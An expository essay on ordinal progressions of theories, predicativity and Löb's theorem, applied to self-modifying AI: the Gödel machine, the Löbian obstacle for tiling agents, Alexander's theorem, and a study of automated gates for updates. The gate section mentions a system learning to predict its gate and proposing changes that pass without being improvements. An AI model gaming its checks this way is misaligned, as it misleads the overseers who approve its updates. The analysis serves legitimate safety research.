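Turing had hoped to measure the depth of a theorem by the smallest ordinal at which the series proves it. This measure fails because he showed that every truth of the form he considered can be proved using some notation for ω + 1. *Automatic structures and the problem of natural well-orderings* describes his partial remedy, which was to allow only notations from a restricted class.

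The measure works well with a fixed, standard system of notations. The logician Lev Beklemishev, building on work by Ulf Schmerl, starts from a theory much weaker than PA and repeatedly adds the statement that the theory so far is consistent, following the usual notations for ordinals. After ε₀ rounds, the series proves exactly the sentences of the form "every number has property P" that PA proves. Matching PA + Con(PA) in the same way takes ε₀ · 2 rounds. A weak reasoner with the standard notations can therefore recover a large part of what PA proves by repeating one simple step.

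Walsh reports that nobody has a convincing definition of a standard or natural ordinal notation, and that the choice of notation can distort results in both directions. Kreisel showed that induction along a sufficiently strange description of ω proves the consistency of any reasonable theory. Beklemishev showed that for any theory and any ordinal with a notation, induction along some description of that ordinal is too weak to prove the theory's consistency. So the size of an ordinal alone tells us very little about what a reasoner can do with it.

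### Feferman's theorem

The twin prime conjecture is that for every n there is a pair of primes above n that differ by 2. If there is no such pair above some n, a search will never establish this, so Turing's theorem does not cover the conjecture. Turing conjectured that repeating local reflection would prove every arithmetical truth, including those of this more complex form.

Feferman refuted the conjecture in 1962. According to *In memoriam Solomon Feferman 1928–2016*, a series built with local reflection does not prove even all truths of the form "for every x there is a y", however far it goes. Goodstein's theorem is an example. As with a single round of local reflection, everything the series proves follows from PA and true sentences of the form "every number has property P". Goodstein's theorem does not follow from these, so the series never proves it, whatever genuine notations we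 choose.

With uniform reflection in place of local reflection, Turing's conjecture is correct. Feferman proved that for every true sentence of arithmetic, some notation gives a series that proves it. His proof was difficult, but Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024), in *Feferman's completeness theorem*, give a simpler one in three steps:

1. For any arithmetical sentence φ, there is an ordering L of numbers, which a program can compute, that is well-ordered if and only if φ is true. The numbers in L encode partial attempts to refute φ. Each attempt comes after all its extensions in the order, so a refutation that goes on forever gives an endless descent.
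2. PA with induction along L proves φ.
3. Repeating uniform reflection along L, with one extra step at the end, proves induction along L.

This generalizes Turing's trick. Someone who does not know whether φ is true does not know whether L is well-ordered, and so does not know whether the theories built along L are sound.

Pakhomov and colleagues also find how long the series has to be. They give Feferman's own upper bound as ω^(ω^(ω+1)), while Walsh's survey has the smaller figure ω^(ω^ω + 1). The new bound is ω^ω, far below both, and depends on how many times a sentence alternates between "for every" and "there is". A Π₁ sentence has only "for every" in front of a property that a calculation can check, a Π₂ sentence has "for every … there is", and a Π₃ sentence has "for every … there is … for every". For true sentences of class Π_{2n+1}, the results are:

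- Along arbitrary orderings that a program can compute, length ω^n + 1 is enough. Length ω^n is too short even for some true Π_{2n} sentences, when n is at least 1.
- Along notations in Kleene's O, length ω^{n+1} + 1 is enough.

For n = 0, the second result gives Turing's ω + 1. The twin prime conjecture is Π₂, so it also counts as Π₃, since an unused quantifier can be added. If the conjecture is true, it can be proved using some notation for ω² + 1. Notations for ordinals below ω^ω suffice to prove every arithmetical truth, and no smaller bound works for all of them.

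The sharper bound uses a theorem of Christopher Ash and Julia Knight, which supplies an ordering of length exactly ω^n if φ is true. If φ is false, the ordering contains a copy of the rational numbers, and so has an infinite descending sequence. Two orderings may therefore come from almost identical programs and look alike however long we examine them, even though only one is well-ordered.

### Following one path through the notations

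So far, each truth has had its own notation. A system could instead follow a single path through O. Such a path contains one notation for each ordinal that has any, and each notation builds on those below it. Feferman showed that some paths give a series of theories that proves every arithmetical truth. But Walsh notes that identifying such a path is harder than identifying the arithmetical truths.

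Feferman and the logician Clifford Spector showed, also in 1962, that other paths remain incomplete even though they pass through every ordinal that has a notation. One way to obtain such a path uses a code c that is not a genuine notation. There are endless descents from c, but they are too complicated for any definition in a large class to describe. The genuine notations below c form a path through all the ordinals that have notations, and the theory for c includes every theory along it. Feferman and Spector chose c so that its theory is consistent. Since a program can list the axioms of this theory, Gödel's first theorem implies that the theory, and therefore everything along the path, leaves some truths unproved, including some of the simple form that Turing considered.

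Going further along the ordinals therefore does not guarantee reaching a particular truth. One path reaches it as early as ω + 1, under a suitable description of that ordinal, while another never reaches it.

### Earning each step

To keep the choice of notation from adding unproved truths, Kreisel proposed that a system may use the theory for a notation only after an earlier theory in the series has proved that the notation is genuine. Logicians call such a series an autonomous progression. The trick with Goldbach's conjecture then gains nothing, because proving that the special code names ω + 1 would already prove the conjecture.

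Feferman and Kurt Schütte worked out how far a progression of this kind goes in predicative mathematics. Predicativists, including Henri Poincaré and Hermann Weyl, hold that a definition of a set must not refer to a totality that includes the set itself. Given the natural numbers, sets of numbers therefore come in levels, and in a definition at one level, "all sets" can mean only all sets at lower levels. *Derivatives of normal functions in reverse mathematics* (2019) states the condition of autonomy for these levels: one may go up to level α only after establishing, at some level β below α, that there is a well-ordering of length α.

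The first ordinal that this procedure cannot reach is Γ₀, which is much larger than ε₀. Its definition uses a series of functions φ_α due to Oswald Veblen:

- φ₀(β) = ω^β.
- φ₁ lists the ordinals that φ₀ leaves unchanged, so φ₁(0) = ε₀ and φ₁(1) = ε₁.
- φ₂ lists the ordinals that φ₁ leaves unchanged, starting with the first α for which ε_α = α.
- In general, φ_α lists the ordinals that all the earlier functions leave unchanged.

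Let γ₀ = 1 and γₙ₊₁ = φ_{γₙ}(0). Then γ₁ is ε₀, γ₂ is φ_{ε₀}(0), and Γ₀ is the first ordinal above all the γₙ. Once the progression has reached γₙ, it can prove that γₙ₊₁ is well-ordered and move up to it. It therefore reaches every ordinal below Γ₀, but not Γ₀ itself. *Computational reverse mathematics and foundational analysis* (2018) dates the result to papers by Feferman (1964) and Schütte (1964, 1965).

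A program could carry out the whole progression. It would search for proofs that orderings are well-ordered, add the next theory each time it found such a proof, and then keep searching. Nobody would have to supply notations, and every step would rest on an earlier proof and the rule for taking steps. The gain is large. The first step beyond the starting level takes the program past ε₀, which measures the strength of PA. Weaver, whose objections come below, grants that predicative systems can develop most of core mathematics.

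Like every sound closed system with enough arithmetic, the program cannot prove every truth, and some of the truths it cannot prove are not disguised consistency statements. *Predicatively unprovable termination of the Ackermannian Goodstein process* (2019) describes a variant of Goodstein's sequences based on the fast-growing Ackermann function. These sequences always end, but predicative methods in Feferman and Schütte's sense cannot prove that they do. Kruskal's theorem is another example. It states that in any infinite sequence of finite trees, some tree embeds in a later one.

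### Is Γ₀ the right limit?

This progression stops at Γ₀, but it is disputed whether a predicativist would have to stop there. In *Predicativity beyond Γ₀*, the mathematician Nik Weaver argues that the progression is both too strong and too weak to describe predicative reasoning.

It is too strong, in his view, because each step uses more induction than has been proved. A proof that a notation a is genuine establishes induction up to a for sets of numbers, but concluding that the theory for a is sound requires induction for the property "the theory for b is sound". Someone who accepts unrestricted set formation can form the set of all b with this property, but a predicativist is not entitled to assume that this set exists.

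In his other objection, Weaver grants that whenever a predicativist proves that a is a notation, they may infer that the theorems of the theory for a are true. He argues that they should then also accept the general statement "for every a, if a is a notation, the theorems of its theory are true", which is enough to prove that Γ₀ is well-ordered. Moreover, the step from γₙ to γₙ₊₁ is essentially the same for every n, so someone who understands it once and accepts ordinary induction could apparently conclude that every γₙ is well-ordered, and therefore that Γ₀ is too.

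Several logicians answered Weaver on a mailing list in 2006. Harvey Friedman, in *Weaver's error?*, replied that following a rule is different from accepting that the rule is valid. Feferman was describing what predicativists do, without claiming to reason as one himself. Friedman also doubted that anyone had given a fundamental analysis of predicativity, but he valued Γ₀ as an interesting stopping place that fits the informal idea.

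Aatu Koskensilta made a similar distinction in *"Refutation" of the Feferman-Schutte analysis of predicativism* (2006). Perhaps a predicativist who accepts that a is a notation can also accept reflection for its theory, but our reason for believing this in general may use concepts the predicativist rejects. In an earlier post, he illustrated the gap with a very strong set theory, ZFC plus the existence of a measurable cardinal. Someone who doubts this theory can still check, for any given number, that it does not encode a proof of a contradiction. Someone who believes the theory can predict that every such check will succeed, but the doubter has no reason to accept that general statement.

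Koskensilta's example shows that someone can accept every case without accepting the general statement. It does not fully answer Weaver, because the doubter in the example has no common reason for accepting the individual cases, whereas the proofs for the γₙ follow one visible pattern. Koskensilta suggests that only someone with a general concept of a well-founded tree can see this pattern. On this view, predicativists lack that concept but could still transform proofs directly for each particular notation. Weaver replied that Kreisel had made essentially the same suggestion without showing how to carry it out.

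William Tait defended the possibility of such limits in *Nik Weaver's conceptualism and the correctness of the Schütte-Feferman analysis* (2006), since every deduction in a system can be valid on some conception of mathematics even if the general claim that they are all valid is not. But he agreed with the core of Weaver's first objection. Before using formulas of a new level, a predicativist has to know that they are meaningful, which for Tait means knowing that unpacking their definitions always ends. A proof at a lower level rules out only the endless unpackings that belong to the restricted levels it covers, so others remain possible. Tait did not think that anyone had really answered this point.

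Feferman also wrote a detailed reply to Weaver. According to *Feferman-Schutte*, Weaver's answer to Tait, the reply did not address this difficulty directly, and Weaver had the impression that Feferman thought the debate would be better focused on his later systems. Several of these systems do not use ordinals in their rules but still lead to exactly the ordinals below Γ₀. One of them adds principles about truth to PA and is meant to capture everything that someone who accepts PA ought to accept. This agreement supports Γ₀, but not decisively, because Weaver argues that each system contains some step that a predicativist could not justify.

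Others have proposed higher limits. Weaver argues that predicative methods reach the "small Veblen ordinal", well above Γ₀, and probably go further. In *Hierarchies of Tarskian truth predicates* (2022), he builds a hierarchy of truth predicates that handles all ordinals below Γ₀ by level ω and passes Γ₀ one level later. In *Poincaré–Weyl's Predicativity* (2024), Avron develops a set theory from a different account of what Poincaré and Weyl meant, and defines Γ₀ and much larger ordinals in it. These proposals rely on different ideas of what a predicativist may accept, so a proof that one system passes Γ₀ does not settle the dispute.

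The limit for a program that follows only the autonomous rule is Γ₀, regardless of what a predicativist ought to accept. If its designers add Weaver's general statement about notations, the program can prove that Γ₀ is well-ordered and continue from there.

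## Whether a system can trust the successor it builds

A program that adds reflection principles to its theory becomes stronger, but the old theory never proves that the new one is sound. A cautious designer might therefore require the system to prove that each change is good before making it. If the system's axioms are true, this rule keeps bad changes out. But a system that follows the rule strictly may be able to approve only successors that prove less than it does, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

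### Löb's theorem

Let T be PA or any stronger theory whose axioms a program can recognise, and let Prov(⌜φ⌝) express that T proves φ. Löb's theorem is:

If T proves Prov(⌜φ⌝) → φ, then T proves φ.

T proves "if T proves φ, then φ" only when it also proves φ. For example, PA does not prove Goodstein's theorem, so it does not prove "if PA proves Goodstein's theorem, then every Goodstein sequence reaches 0".

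The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem:

1. Suppose T proves Prov(⌜φ⌝) → φ, and let U be T with ¬φ as an extra axiom.
2. U proves ¬φ, so it also proves ¬Prov(⌜φ⌝), which expresses that T does not prove φ.
3. If T does not prove φ, then adding ¬φ to T causes no contradiction. U can prove this elementary fact about proofs, so U proves Con(U).
4. By Gödel's second theorem, U is therefore inconsistent. Since adding ¬φ to T produces a contradiction, T proves φ.

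Gödel's second theorem is also a special case of Löb's. If φ is 0 = 1, then Prov(⌜φ⌝) → φ is equivalent to Con(T), so by Löb's theorem a theory that proves its own consistency also proves 0 = 1.

### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes the best-known design that requires a proof before each change. One part of the machine's initial code interacts with the environment, using any ordinary learning algorithm, and another part searches for proofs. The axioms for these proofs describe the hardware, the initial code, whatever the designers know about the environment, and a utility function. The utility is typically the machine's expected total reward over the rest of its life, and it takes into account the resources that computation uses, including the search for proofs.

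The proof searcher looks for a program, called switchprog, and a proof that running it now would give higher utility than leaving the code unchanged. When the searcher finds both, the machine runs switchprog, which may rewrite any part of the code, including the searcher.

If the machine leaves its code as it is, the search continues and might later find a better rewrite, so the proof must show that switching now is better than waiting. For example, if a small gain in speed would delay a much larger improvement, the machine should not be able to prove that the small gain is worth taking. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, relative to its axioms, its resources and its initial method of searching for proofs.

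Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine must ignore any improvement whose usefulness it cannot prove. Its axioms may be too weak, or the proof may take more time or memory than the machine has. For some contrived environments and utility functions, it never finds a proof for any rewrite and so never changes. People often adopt improvements without a proof because trials went well, and they may accept axioms that the machine lacks. This weakens Schmidhuber's reason for not worrying about the limit, which is that humans cannot do much either if no proof exists.

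### The Löbian obstacle

Yudkowsky and the mathematician Marcello Herreshoff found a further difficulty that arises when a system tries to build another of the same kind. Their paper *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013) calls an agent "tiling" if it will approve the construction of agents very similar to itself, so that the same design repeats like a tile. The most straightforward way of formalising such an agent runs into what they call the Löbian obstacle.

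Suppose a system controls a chemical plant and may act only after its theory T proves that the action is safe. "Safe" means that the tank never overflows in a certain computer model of the plant. The system wants to hand control to a faster successor that uses the same theory and follows the same rule. It cannot predict what the successor will do, but it knows that the successor will act only on proofs in T. To approve the successor, it therefore needs to prove, for every action b,

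"if T proves that b is safe, then b is safe".

By Löb's theorem, T proves "if T proves that b is safe, then b is safe" for a given action b only if T already proves that b is safe. If T proved the general statement that this holds for every action, it would prove it for opening a valve that would flood the tank, and would therefore prove that opening the valve is safe. So a sound T cannot prove the general statement, even though the statement is true. The system cannot approve a faster copy of itself on the grounds that whatever T proves safe is safe, although the copy would be exactly as reliable as the original.

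In an online discussion, *Here's a concrete way you could try to get stable self-modification*, one participant suggested requiring a proof of safety for every change and accepting the loss of safe changes that have no proof. The reply was that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had started with this obvious strategy, and that it falls short for a reason other than the loss of some safe changes. The obstacle is more serious because it affects the successors that such a system most needs to approve.

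The system can still approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. A safety claim has the form "every number has property P", since it states that there is no overflow at step 0, 1, 2 and so on. If a theory proved a false safety claim, there would be an overflow at some step. Tracing the model's run up to that step would give a proof of the overflow within the same theory, so the theory would be inconsistent. A system that can prove the successor's theory consistent can therefore also prove that the safety claims proved in that theory are true.

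Let T₀ be PA, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ + Con(Tₙ), as in the series of repeated additions. A system that starts with T₃ can approve the following chain:

- T₃ proves Con(T₂), so the system can approve a successor that uses T₂.
- T₂ proves Con(T₁), so this successor can approve one that uses T₁.
- T₁ proves Con(PA), so the next successor can approve one that uses PA.
- PA does not prove Con(PA), so the successor that uses PA cannot approve another that uses PA or anything stronger.

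The system gets three successors, each with a weaker theory than the one before. No other choice of theories can give a longer chain if every theory contains PA. The second-to-last theory proves that the last is consistent, so it also proves Con(PA) and contains T₁. By the same reasoning, the theory before that contains T₂, and so on. With four successors, the starting theory would have to contain T₄, but T₃ does not contain T₄ because it does not prove Con(T₃).

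A system that uses PA can still approve successors that use weaker theories, because PA proves the consistency of any theory that uses only finitely many of its axioms. A weaker theory need not make a worse plant controller. A successor that uses T₂ on a faster machine may find more useful proofs in a year than its predecessor could, and nobody expects the safety of a valve to depend on Con(T₂). But under this rule, the system can only move to weaker theories, while a program that simply follows an instruction to add Con(Tₙ) moves to a stronger theory each time.

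### Alexander's theorem

The mathematician Samuel Alexander proved a more general result of this kind. In *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019), he considers agents that have no contact with the outside world and spend eternity asserting the mathematical facts they know. He ranks them by the ordinals for which they know notations.

His notations are programs. A program counts as a notation if everything it prints is also a notation, and it names the smallest ordinal greater than every ordinal its outputs name. A program that stops without printing anything names 0. A program that prints that program and then stops names 1. One that prints the notations for 0, 1, 2 and so on forever names ω. This is a simpler version of Kleene's system O, and as with O, no program can list all the notations and nothing else.

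For an agent X, let ‖X‖ be the smallest ordinal greater than all those for which X knows a notation. X must know that the program is a genuine notation, which is more than being able to write it down. Alexander calls ‖X‖ the agent's intelligence. The theorem is that if X knows the code of another agent Y, and knows that Y is truthful, then ‖X‖ > ‖Y‖. The proof goes as follows:

1. Since X knows Y's code, X can write a program P that prints exactly the programs that Y would assert to be notations.
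2. Since X knows that Y is truthful, X knows that everything P prints is a genuine notation.
3. By the definition of a notation, X therefore knows that P is one too.
4. P names the smallest ordinal greater than all those for which Y knows a notation, which is ‖Y‖. X therefore knows a notation for ‖Y‖, so ‖X‖ is greater.

For example, if Y knows notations for all the finite ordinals but no others, then ‖Y‖ is ω. X can work out that P names an ordinal above all of these, so ‖X‖ is at least ω + 1.

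An agent therefore cannot know both its own code and its own truthfulness, because ‖X‖ cannot be greater than itself. William Reinhardt had already proved this in 1985. A truthful agent that knows its code can print a copy of itself, but it cannot know that the copy is truthful. There is also no endless sequence of agents in which each knows the code and truthfulness of the next, because ordinals cannot decrease forever. This conclusion doesn't involve ‖X‖, so readers can accept it even if they reject ‖X‖ as a measure of intelligence.

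The theorem depends on these assumptions:

- Both agents are truthful, and they know everything that follows from what they know.
- For each agent, some program can list everything that it knows.
- X knows that a program is a notation if all its outputs are.
- X knows enough of Y's code to write a program that lists what Y would assert.
- X knows that Y is truthful, at least about notations.

A later paper, *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law* (Alexander, 2020), answers the objection that Y might require too much computation to simulate. X can write P by inserting Y's code into a simulator, and can reason about P without running it.

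### Does it count against an intelligence explosion?

In an intelligence explosion, machines design more intelligent machines, which design still more intelligent ones. Alexander argues that his theorem is evidence against this. A system that designs a successor will presumably know the successor's code. If it wants the successor to be highly intelligent, it will also design it to believe no mathematical falsehoods. The designer then knows both the successor's code and that its mathematical beliefs are true, so by the theorem the successor must be less intelligent than the designer. Alexander claims to have shown only that an explosion is not inevitable.

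The argument's weak step is to infer that a system that designs a truthful successor knows the successor is truthful. Suppose a system that reasons in PA follows an instruction to build a successor with uniform reflection for PA as an extra axiom. The successor is sound, and the ordinals for which it can prove induction extend up to ε₁ instead of ε₀. The designer knows the successor's code but cannot prove that the successor is sound. The theorem allows a system to build a successor whose ordinal is at least as large as its own, but implies that the system cannot know both the successor's code and that the successor is truthful.

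The measure is also narrow. Alexander defends it by arguing that naming ever larger ordinals takes creativity and an ability to generalise, and that no agent can name them all. This makes it a reasonable measure of one mathematical ability, but it compares what agents would assert given unlimited time, so speed doesn't count. Alexander accepts that a successor might be faster than its designer and better at solving practical problems, even though its knowledge of ordinals must be smaller. He compares this to a game invented by Kirby and Paris, in which a hydra seems to grow as the player cuts off its heads but always dies eventually. He also notes that the agent with the larger ordinal may not know everything the other knows.

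A chain of designers cannot go on forever if each knows the next one's code and knows that it is truthful, but there may be no fixed limit on the chain's length. T_ω, the union of all the theories Tₙ, proves that each of them is consistent. A system that uses T_ω can therefore approve a successor that uses Tₙ for any n it chooses. If it chooses T₁₀₀₀₀₀₀, a million more successors can follow. Each theory in the chain is weaker than the one before, but the chain could still outlast any practical project.

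Alexander also considers successors that learn from the world. At any moment, a successor has made only finitely many observations, so he suggests telling the designer all of them before comparing the two. The theorem then still holds, but its conclusion is weaker, because the designer has been given knowledge it lacked when it built the successor. The successor may still know more than its designer did at that time.

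Alexander points out a way to escape the theorem. Suppose X and X′ each write part of Y's code and keep it secret from each other. Neither knows all of Y's code, so Y may have a larger ordinal than either. He compares this to the Knight–Darwin law in biology, which states that no line of organisms can continue forever with a single parent in every generation. Similarly, he argues, an endless line of truthful systems in which each creator knows its creation is truthful must occasionally include a system with more than one creator. This assumes that a lone creator always knows the code of what it creates.

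Secrecy removes the knowledge that the theorem requires, but this doesn't show how X and X′ would make Y more capable. They would also need some other reason to believe Y is truthful. Alexander notes that if a single system created both X and X′ and could work out Y's code and truthfulness from theirs, Y's ordinal would have to be smaller than that system's. The collaboration therefore doesn't give a closed group of systems an unlimited supply of new knowledge.

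### Ways round the obstacle

Researchers have proposed several ways for a system to trust itself or a similar successor. Each restores some of the system's trust in itself but requires giving something up. None lets the system prove a truth of arithmetic that it could not prove before, unless someone has added that truth as an axiom.

**Parametric polymorphism.** Yudkowsky and Herreshoff proposed that a system should reason about an unspecified number κ, which stands for how many further levels of trust it has. One way to do this is to add to PA a symbol κ for a natural number and, for every formula φ, the axiom

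if κ > 0 and this theory proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

"This theory" includes the new axioms themselves, which are true for every value of κ. When κ is 0, they are vacuously true. If all the theory's theorems are true when κ is 0, then the axioms are true when κ is 1, and so on for every larger number.

Suppose the system has to show that the plant is safe for the next κ steps. It can prove that a successor with the same theory will keep the plant safe for κ − 1 steps after the handover, if κ > 0. Each successor can approve another in the same way, so the theory never has to change. But the guarantee covers only κ steps, and the system cannot turn it into a proof that the plant will be safe forever.

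In the discussion of *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, a 2014 LessWrong post, one participant thought the chain would end when some successor discovered that κ was too small. Another replied that such an agent never discovers anything about κ and can always approve a successor. The reply fits the axioms above, because everything the theory proves is true for every value of κ, so it cannot even prove that κ is greater than 0. For the same reason, the theory proves no new arithmetic. If a theorem doesn't mention κ, replacing κ with 0 throughout its proof makes the new axioms trivial and leaves a proof in PA.

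**Probabilistic reflection.** In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász replaced truth with probability. Their system assigns a probability P(φ) to every sentence φ, including sentences about P itself. For any rational numbers a and b, it satisfies

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1.

The system is therefore certain of its own probabilities to any precision, but it need not know their exact values. Consider a sentence G equivalent to "P(G) < 0.5". If P(G) were below 0.5, the system would be certain of this and have to give G a probability of 1. If P(G) were above 0.5, it would have to give G a probability of 0. So P(G) is exactly 0.5. The system is certain that P(G) lies between 0.499 and 0.501 but unsure whether it is below 0.5, so there is no contradiction.

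MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes the result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem that arithmetic cannot define its own truth. The loophole requires that the system's information about its own probabilities be inexact. The proof shows only that a suitable probability assignment P exists. No program can compute one for a language that includes PA, because such a program could separate the sentences PA proves from those PA refutes, which is impossible.

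Trusting one's own probabilities is also different from approving a successor. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not obstruct agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong did not prove that such agents would approve successors like themselves. Demski and colleagues sketch basic results of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility, using versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses in advance how to respond to whatever it might observe.

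In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them every day as it finds more proofs. The probabilities act as prices in a market, where a share in a sentence is worth 1 if the sentence is true. The program sets its prices so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If the program kept undervaluing sentences that follow a simple pattern, a trader could keep profiting by buying them, so the program must eventually learn the pattern.

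The program also comes to trust its later judgments. Roughly, if it supposes that it will assign φ a high probability on some future day, it already assigns φ a high probability. It learns to expect that a search for a contradiction in PA will find nothing within any time limit that a program can compute. But its probability for Con(PA) never settles at 1, because in the long run only sentences that its theory proves get a probability of 1, and any sentence the theory leaves open gets one strictly between 0 and 1. The program can therefore have good reason to bet on a conjecture before anyone proves it, but not to be certain of it. Its guarantees concern the long run and put no limit on how long its probabilities take to become reliable, and running it would take an impractical amount of computation.

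**Self-verifying theories.** Gödel's second theorem applies only to theories with enough arithmetic. From the 1990s, Dan Willard constructed weaker theories that prove their own consistency. A typical one has subtraction and division but cannot prove that every two numbers have a product. Willard includes an axiom stating that the whole theory, including that axiom, is consistent. Adding such an axiom to PA would produce a contradiction, because the enlarged theory would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out for any consistent theory with that much arithmetic. Willard shows that his weaker theories remain consistent with the axiom added.

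These theories assume their own consistency as an axiom, so their proof of it gives no independent evidence. They also cannot prove some basic facts about multiplication, so a system that started with PA would have to give up some theorems of elementary arithmetic to use this solution.

Sergei Artemov argues that PA can prove its own consistency, in a sense closer to what Hilbert originally had in mind. Hilbert wanted to show that no derivation ends in a contradiction, and Artemov treats this as a series of statements, one for each derivation. He gives a procedure that takes any derivation in PA and produces a proof, also in PA, that the derivation does not end in 0 = 1. PA proves that the procedure always works.

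This does not contradict Gödel, because PA still doesn't prove the single sentence Con(PA). As with Goodstein's theorem, PA proves that every case has a proof, but getting from there to the general statement requires uniform reflection. Artemov's account changes what counts as a proof of consistency, but not PA's theorems. It lets a system verify each derivation that a successor produces, but not prove in advance that all of them will be free of contradiction, which the system needed to do to approve the successor.

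### Judging updates by their results

A system could also test each update instead of trying to prove that the update is good. Many AI systems that modify themselves rely on an automated gate, such as a set of tests or a second model that reviews the changes. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a gate could always make the right decision.

In Moser and colleagues' simplest model, a program scores 1 if it halts and outputs 1 on input 0, and scores 0 otherwise. An update from program p to program q is an improvement if q scores higher. A gate is a program that always halts and either accepts or rejects the update. They prove that no gate accepts every improvement and rejects all other updates.

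Suppose p scores 0. Let q be a program that runs the gate on the proposed update from p to q, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts and 1 if it rejects. (By Kleene's recursion theorem, q can obtain its own code to do this.) If the gate accepts, q scores 0, so the gate has accepted an update that is no improvement. If the gate rejects, q scores 1, so the gate has rejected an improvement.

Moser and colleagues also show that no gate can always find just one improvement in a series of proposals whenever there is one, even if it can read the code that generates the proposals. In their counterexample, the first proposal outputs 0 if the gate selects it and 1 otherwise, and all the others are copies of p. Randomness does not help. If a gate that tosses coins were wrong at most a third of the time on every update, another program could check every possible sequence of tosses and take the majority answer,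 which would always be right. Hiding the gate's code makes it harder to write a program that defeats it, but such a program still exists.

Moser and colleagues say that their methods are classical and that the result about accepting updates is close to Rice's theorem. They do not claim that self-improvement is impossible or that useful gates cannot exist. The programs in these proofs are built only to defeat the gate, and wrongly rejecting one of them would usually do little harm. The practical concern is that a system may learn to predict its gate's decisions and then propose changes that pass without being improvements. The theorems do not apply to a gate that consults a person.

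A gate can easily avoid bad updates by rejecting everything, or avoid missing improvements by accepting everything. Requiring a proof, as the Gödel machine does, is a more useful way to avoid bad updates. But Moser and colleagues show that a gate that requires proofs must miss infinitely many improvements. A program can list all the updates that have proofs, but no program can list all the improvements, because p may score 0 by running forever without giving any sign that it will. If the gate missed only finitely many improvements, adding them to the list of provable updates would give a complete list of improvements.

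Both requirements can be met if the evaluation has limits that the gate can calculate in advance. Suppose each program gets at most T steps to produce its answer, and the gate considers a fixed number of proposals, each generated within a time limit. The gate can then run every proposal and select one that scores higher than p within T steps, if there is one. A program designed to defeat the gate by running it will run out of time and score 0, because the gate takes more than T steps.

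However, the gate is now correct only about scores within the time limit. Moser and colleagues show that each update in a series can raise this score while making the system worse. Suppose a program solves ten tasks correctly but takes too long on all of them. It scores 0 within the limit, although its true score is 10. After the first update, it solves one task quickly, eight slowly and one not at all, so the measured score rises to 1 while the true score falls to 9. Each further update makes the program fast enough on one more task but unable to solve another. After five updates, it solves five tasks quickly and fails the other five, so the measured score has risen from 0 to 5 while the true score has fallen from 10 to 5.

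The loss in this example occurs even though no program tries to deceive the gate and the gate measures the scores correctly. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally testing the programs with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss. They leave open how fast such losses can grow if the system adapts its proposals to the schedule of longer tests.

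## Conclusions that were implied but out of reach

The deductive closure of a theory includes every theorem, even those whose shortest proof has more symbols than there are atoms in the universe. Real reasoners have limited time. Suppose a program searches for proofs by testing every string of symbols, shortest first. If the alphabet has 20 symbols and the program checks 10¹⁸ strings a second, then after a billion years it will still be working through strings of 27 symbols. Hardly any interesting proof is that short. So even when a system can conclude only what its axioms imply, we know very little about what it will conclude in practice.

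### The scandal of deduction

The underlying puzzle is older than modern logic. John Stuart Mill objected in *A System of Logic* (1843) that a syllogism, taken as a proof of its conclusion, assumes what it is meant to prove, because we are not entitled to assert that all men are mortal while we still doubt whether Socrates is. In 1945 the philosopher Carl Hempel made a similar claim about mathematics as a whole. He thought that Pythagoras's theorem may be new to us but contains nothing that was not already in the postulates of geometry.

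D'Agostino and Floridi (2009), in *The enduring scandal of deduction*, explain the theory of information that supports this view. The more possibilities a sentence rules out, the more information it carries, measured in bits as −log₂ of its probability. "The coin landed heads" carries one bit. A sentence that is true in every possible situation has probability 1 and carries none. When premises imply a conclusion, the sentence "if the premises are true, so is the conclusion" is true in every possible situation, so the deduction adds no information. Kolmogorov complexity measures the length of programs rather than improbability, but both measures lead to the idea that deduction never produces anything new.

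Hintikka called this the "scandal of deduction" in 1973. He asked what the point of logic and mathematics is if deduction gives us no new information in any sense. The philosopher Michael Dummett pointed out the absurd consequence that anyone who accepted a theory's axioms would already know all its theorems, and mathematics would just mean writing them down.

Ludwig Wittgenstein answered that a good enough notation would let us see by inspection that a conclusion follows. Truth tables seem to do this for propositional logic, the logic of "not", "and", "or" and "if". A table lists every combination of true and false for the simple sentences, and we only have to check that the conclusion is true in every row where all the premises are. But no mechanical procedure does the same for first-order logic, which adds "for all" and "there is". Hintikka therefore distinguished two kinds of information.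 Deduction can increase "surface" information, which a program can compute. It never increases "depth" information, which no program can compute in general. He still regarded propositional logic as completely uninformative, because truth tables can always determine whether a conclusion follows.

D'Agostino and Floridi object that truth tables do so only in principle. A table for 10 simple sentences has 1,024 rows, but one for 300 has about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Stephen Cook showed in 1971 that a fast method for recognising the logical truths of propositional logic would give fast methods for a large class of other hard problems. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, although nobody has proved it.

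D'Agostino and Floridi's account of informative deduction depends on temporary suppositions. For example, we may know that Anna came by train or by car, that she is late if she came by train, and that she is late if she came by car. To conclude that she is late, we suppose first that she came by train, then that she came by car, and find that she is late either way. Neither supposition follows from the premises, so each is "virtual information" that goes beyond them. D'Agostino and Floridi rank propositional inferences by how deeply such suppositions have to be nested. At any fixed depth, a reasonably fast procedure can check whether an inference is valid. As the depth increases, the procedure gets slower and the inferences it covers approach full propositional logic. On this account, only inferences that need no suppositions are uninformative.

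This is a proposal about how to define information, and someone could prefer the older definition. The follow-up paper *Semantic Information and the Trivialization of Logic* (2013) makes the practical point, which holds under either definition, that real agents can approximate ideal ones more and more closely as their computational resources grow.

### How a new axiom shortens old proofs

A system can prove a theorem that was out of reach by working faster or by adding an axiom that shortens the proof. The new axiom can help even when the theorem already followed from the old ones.

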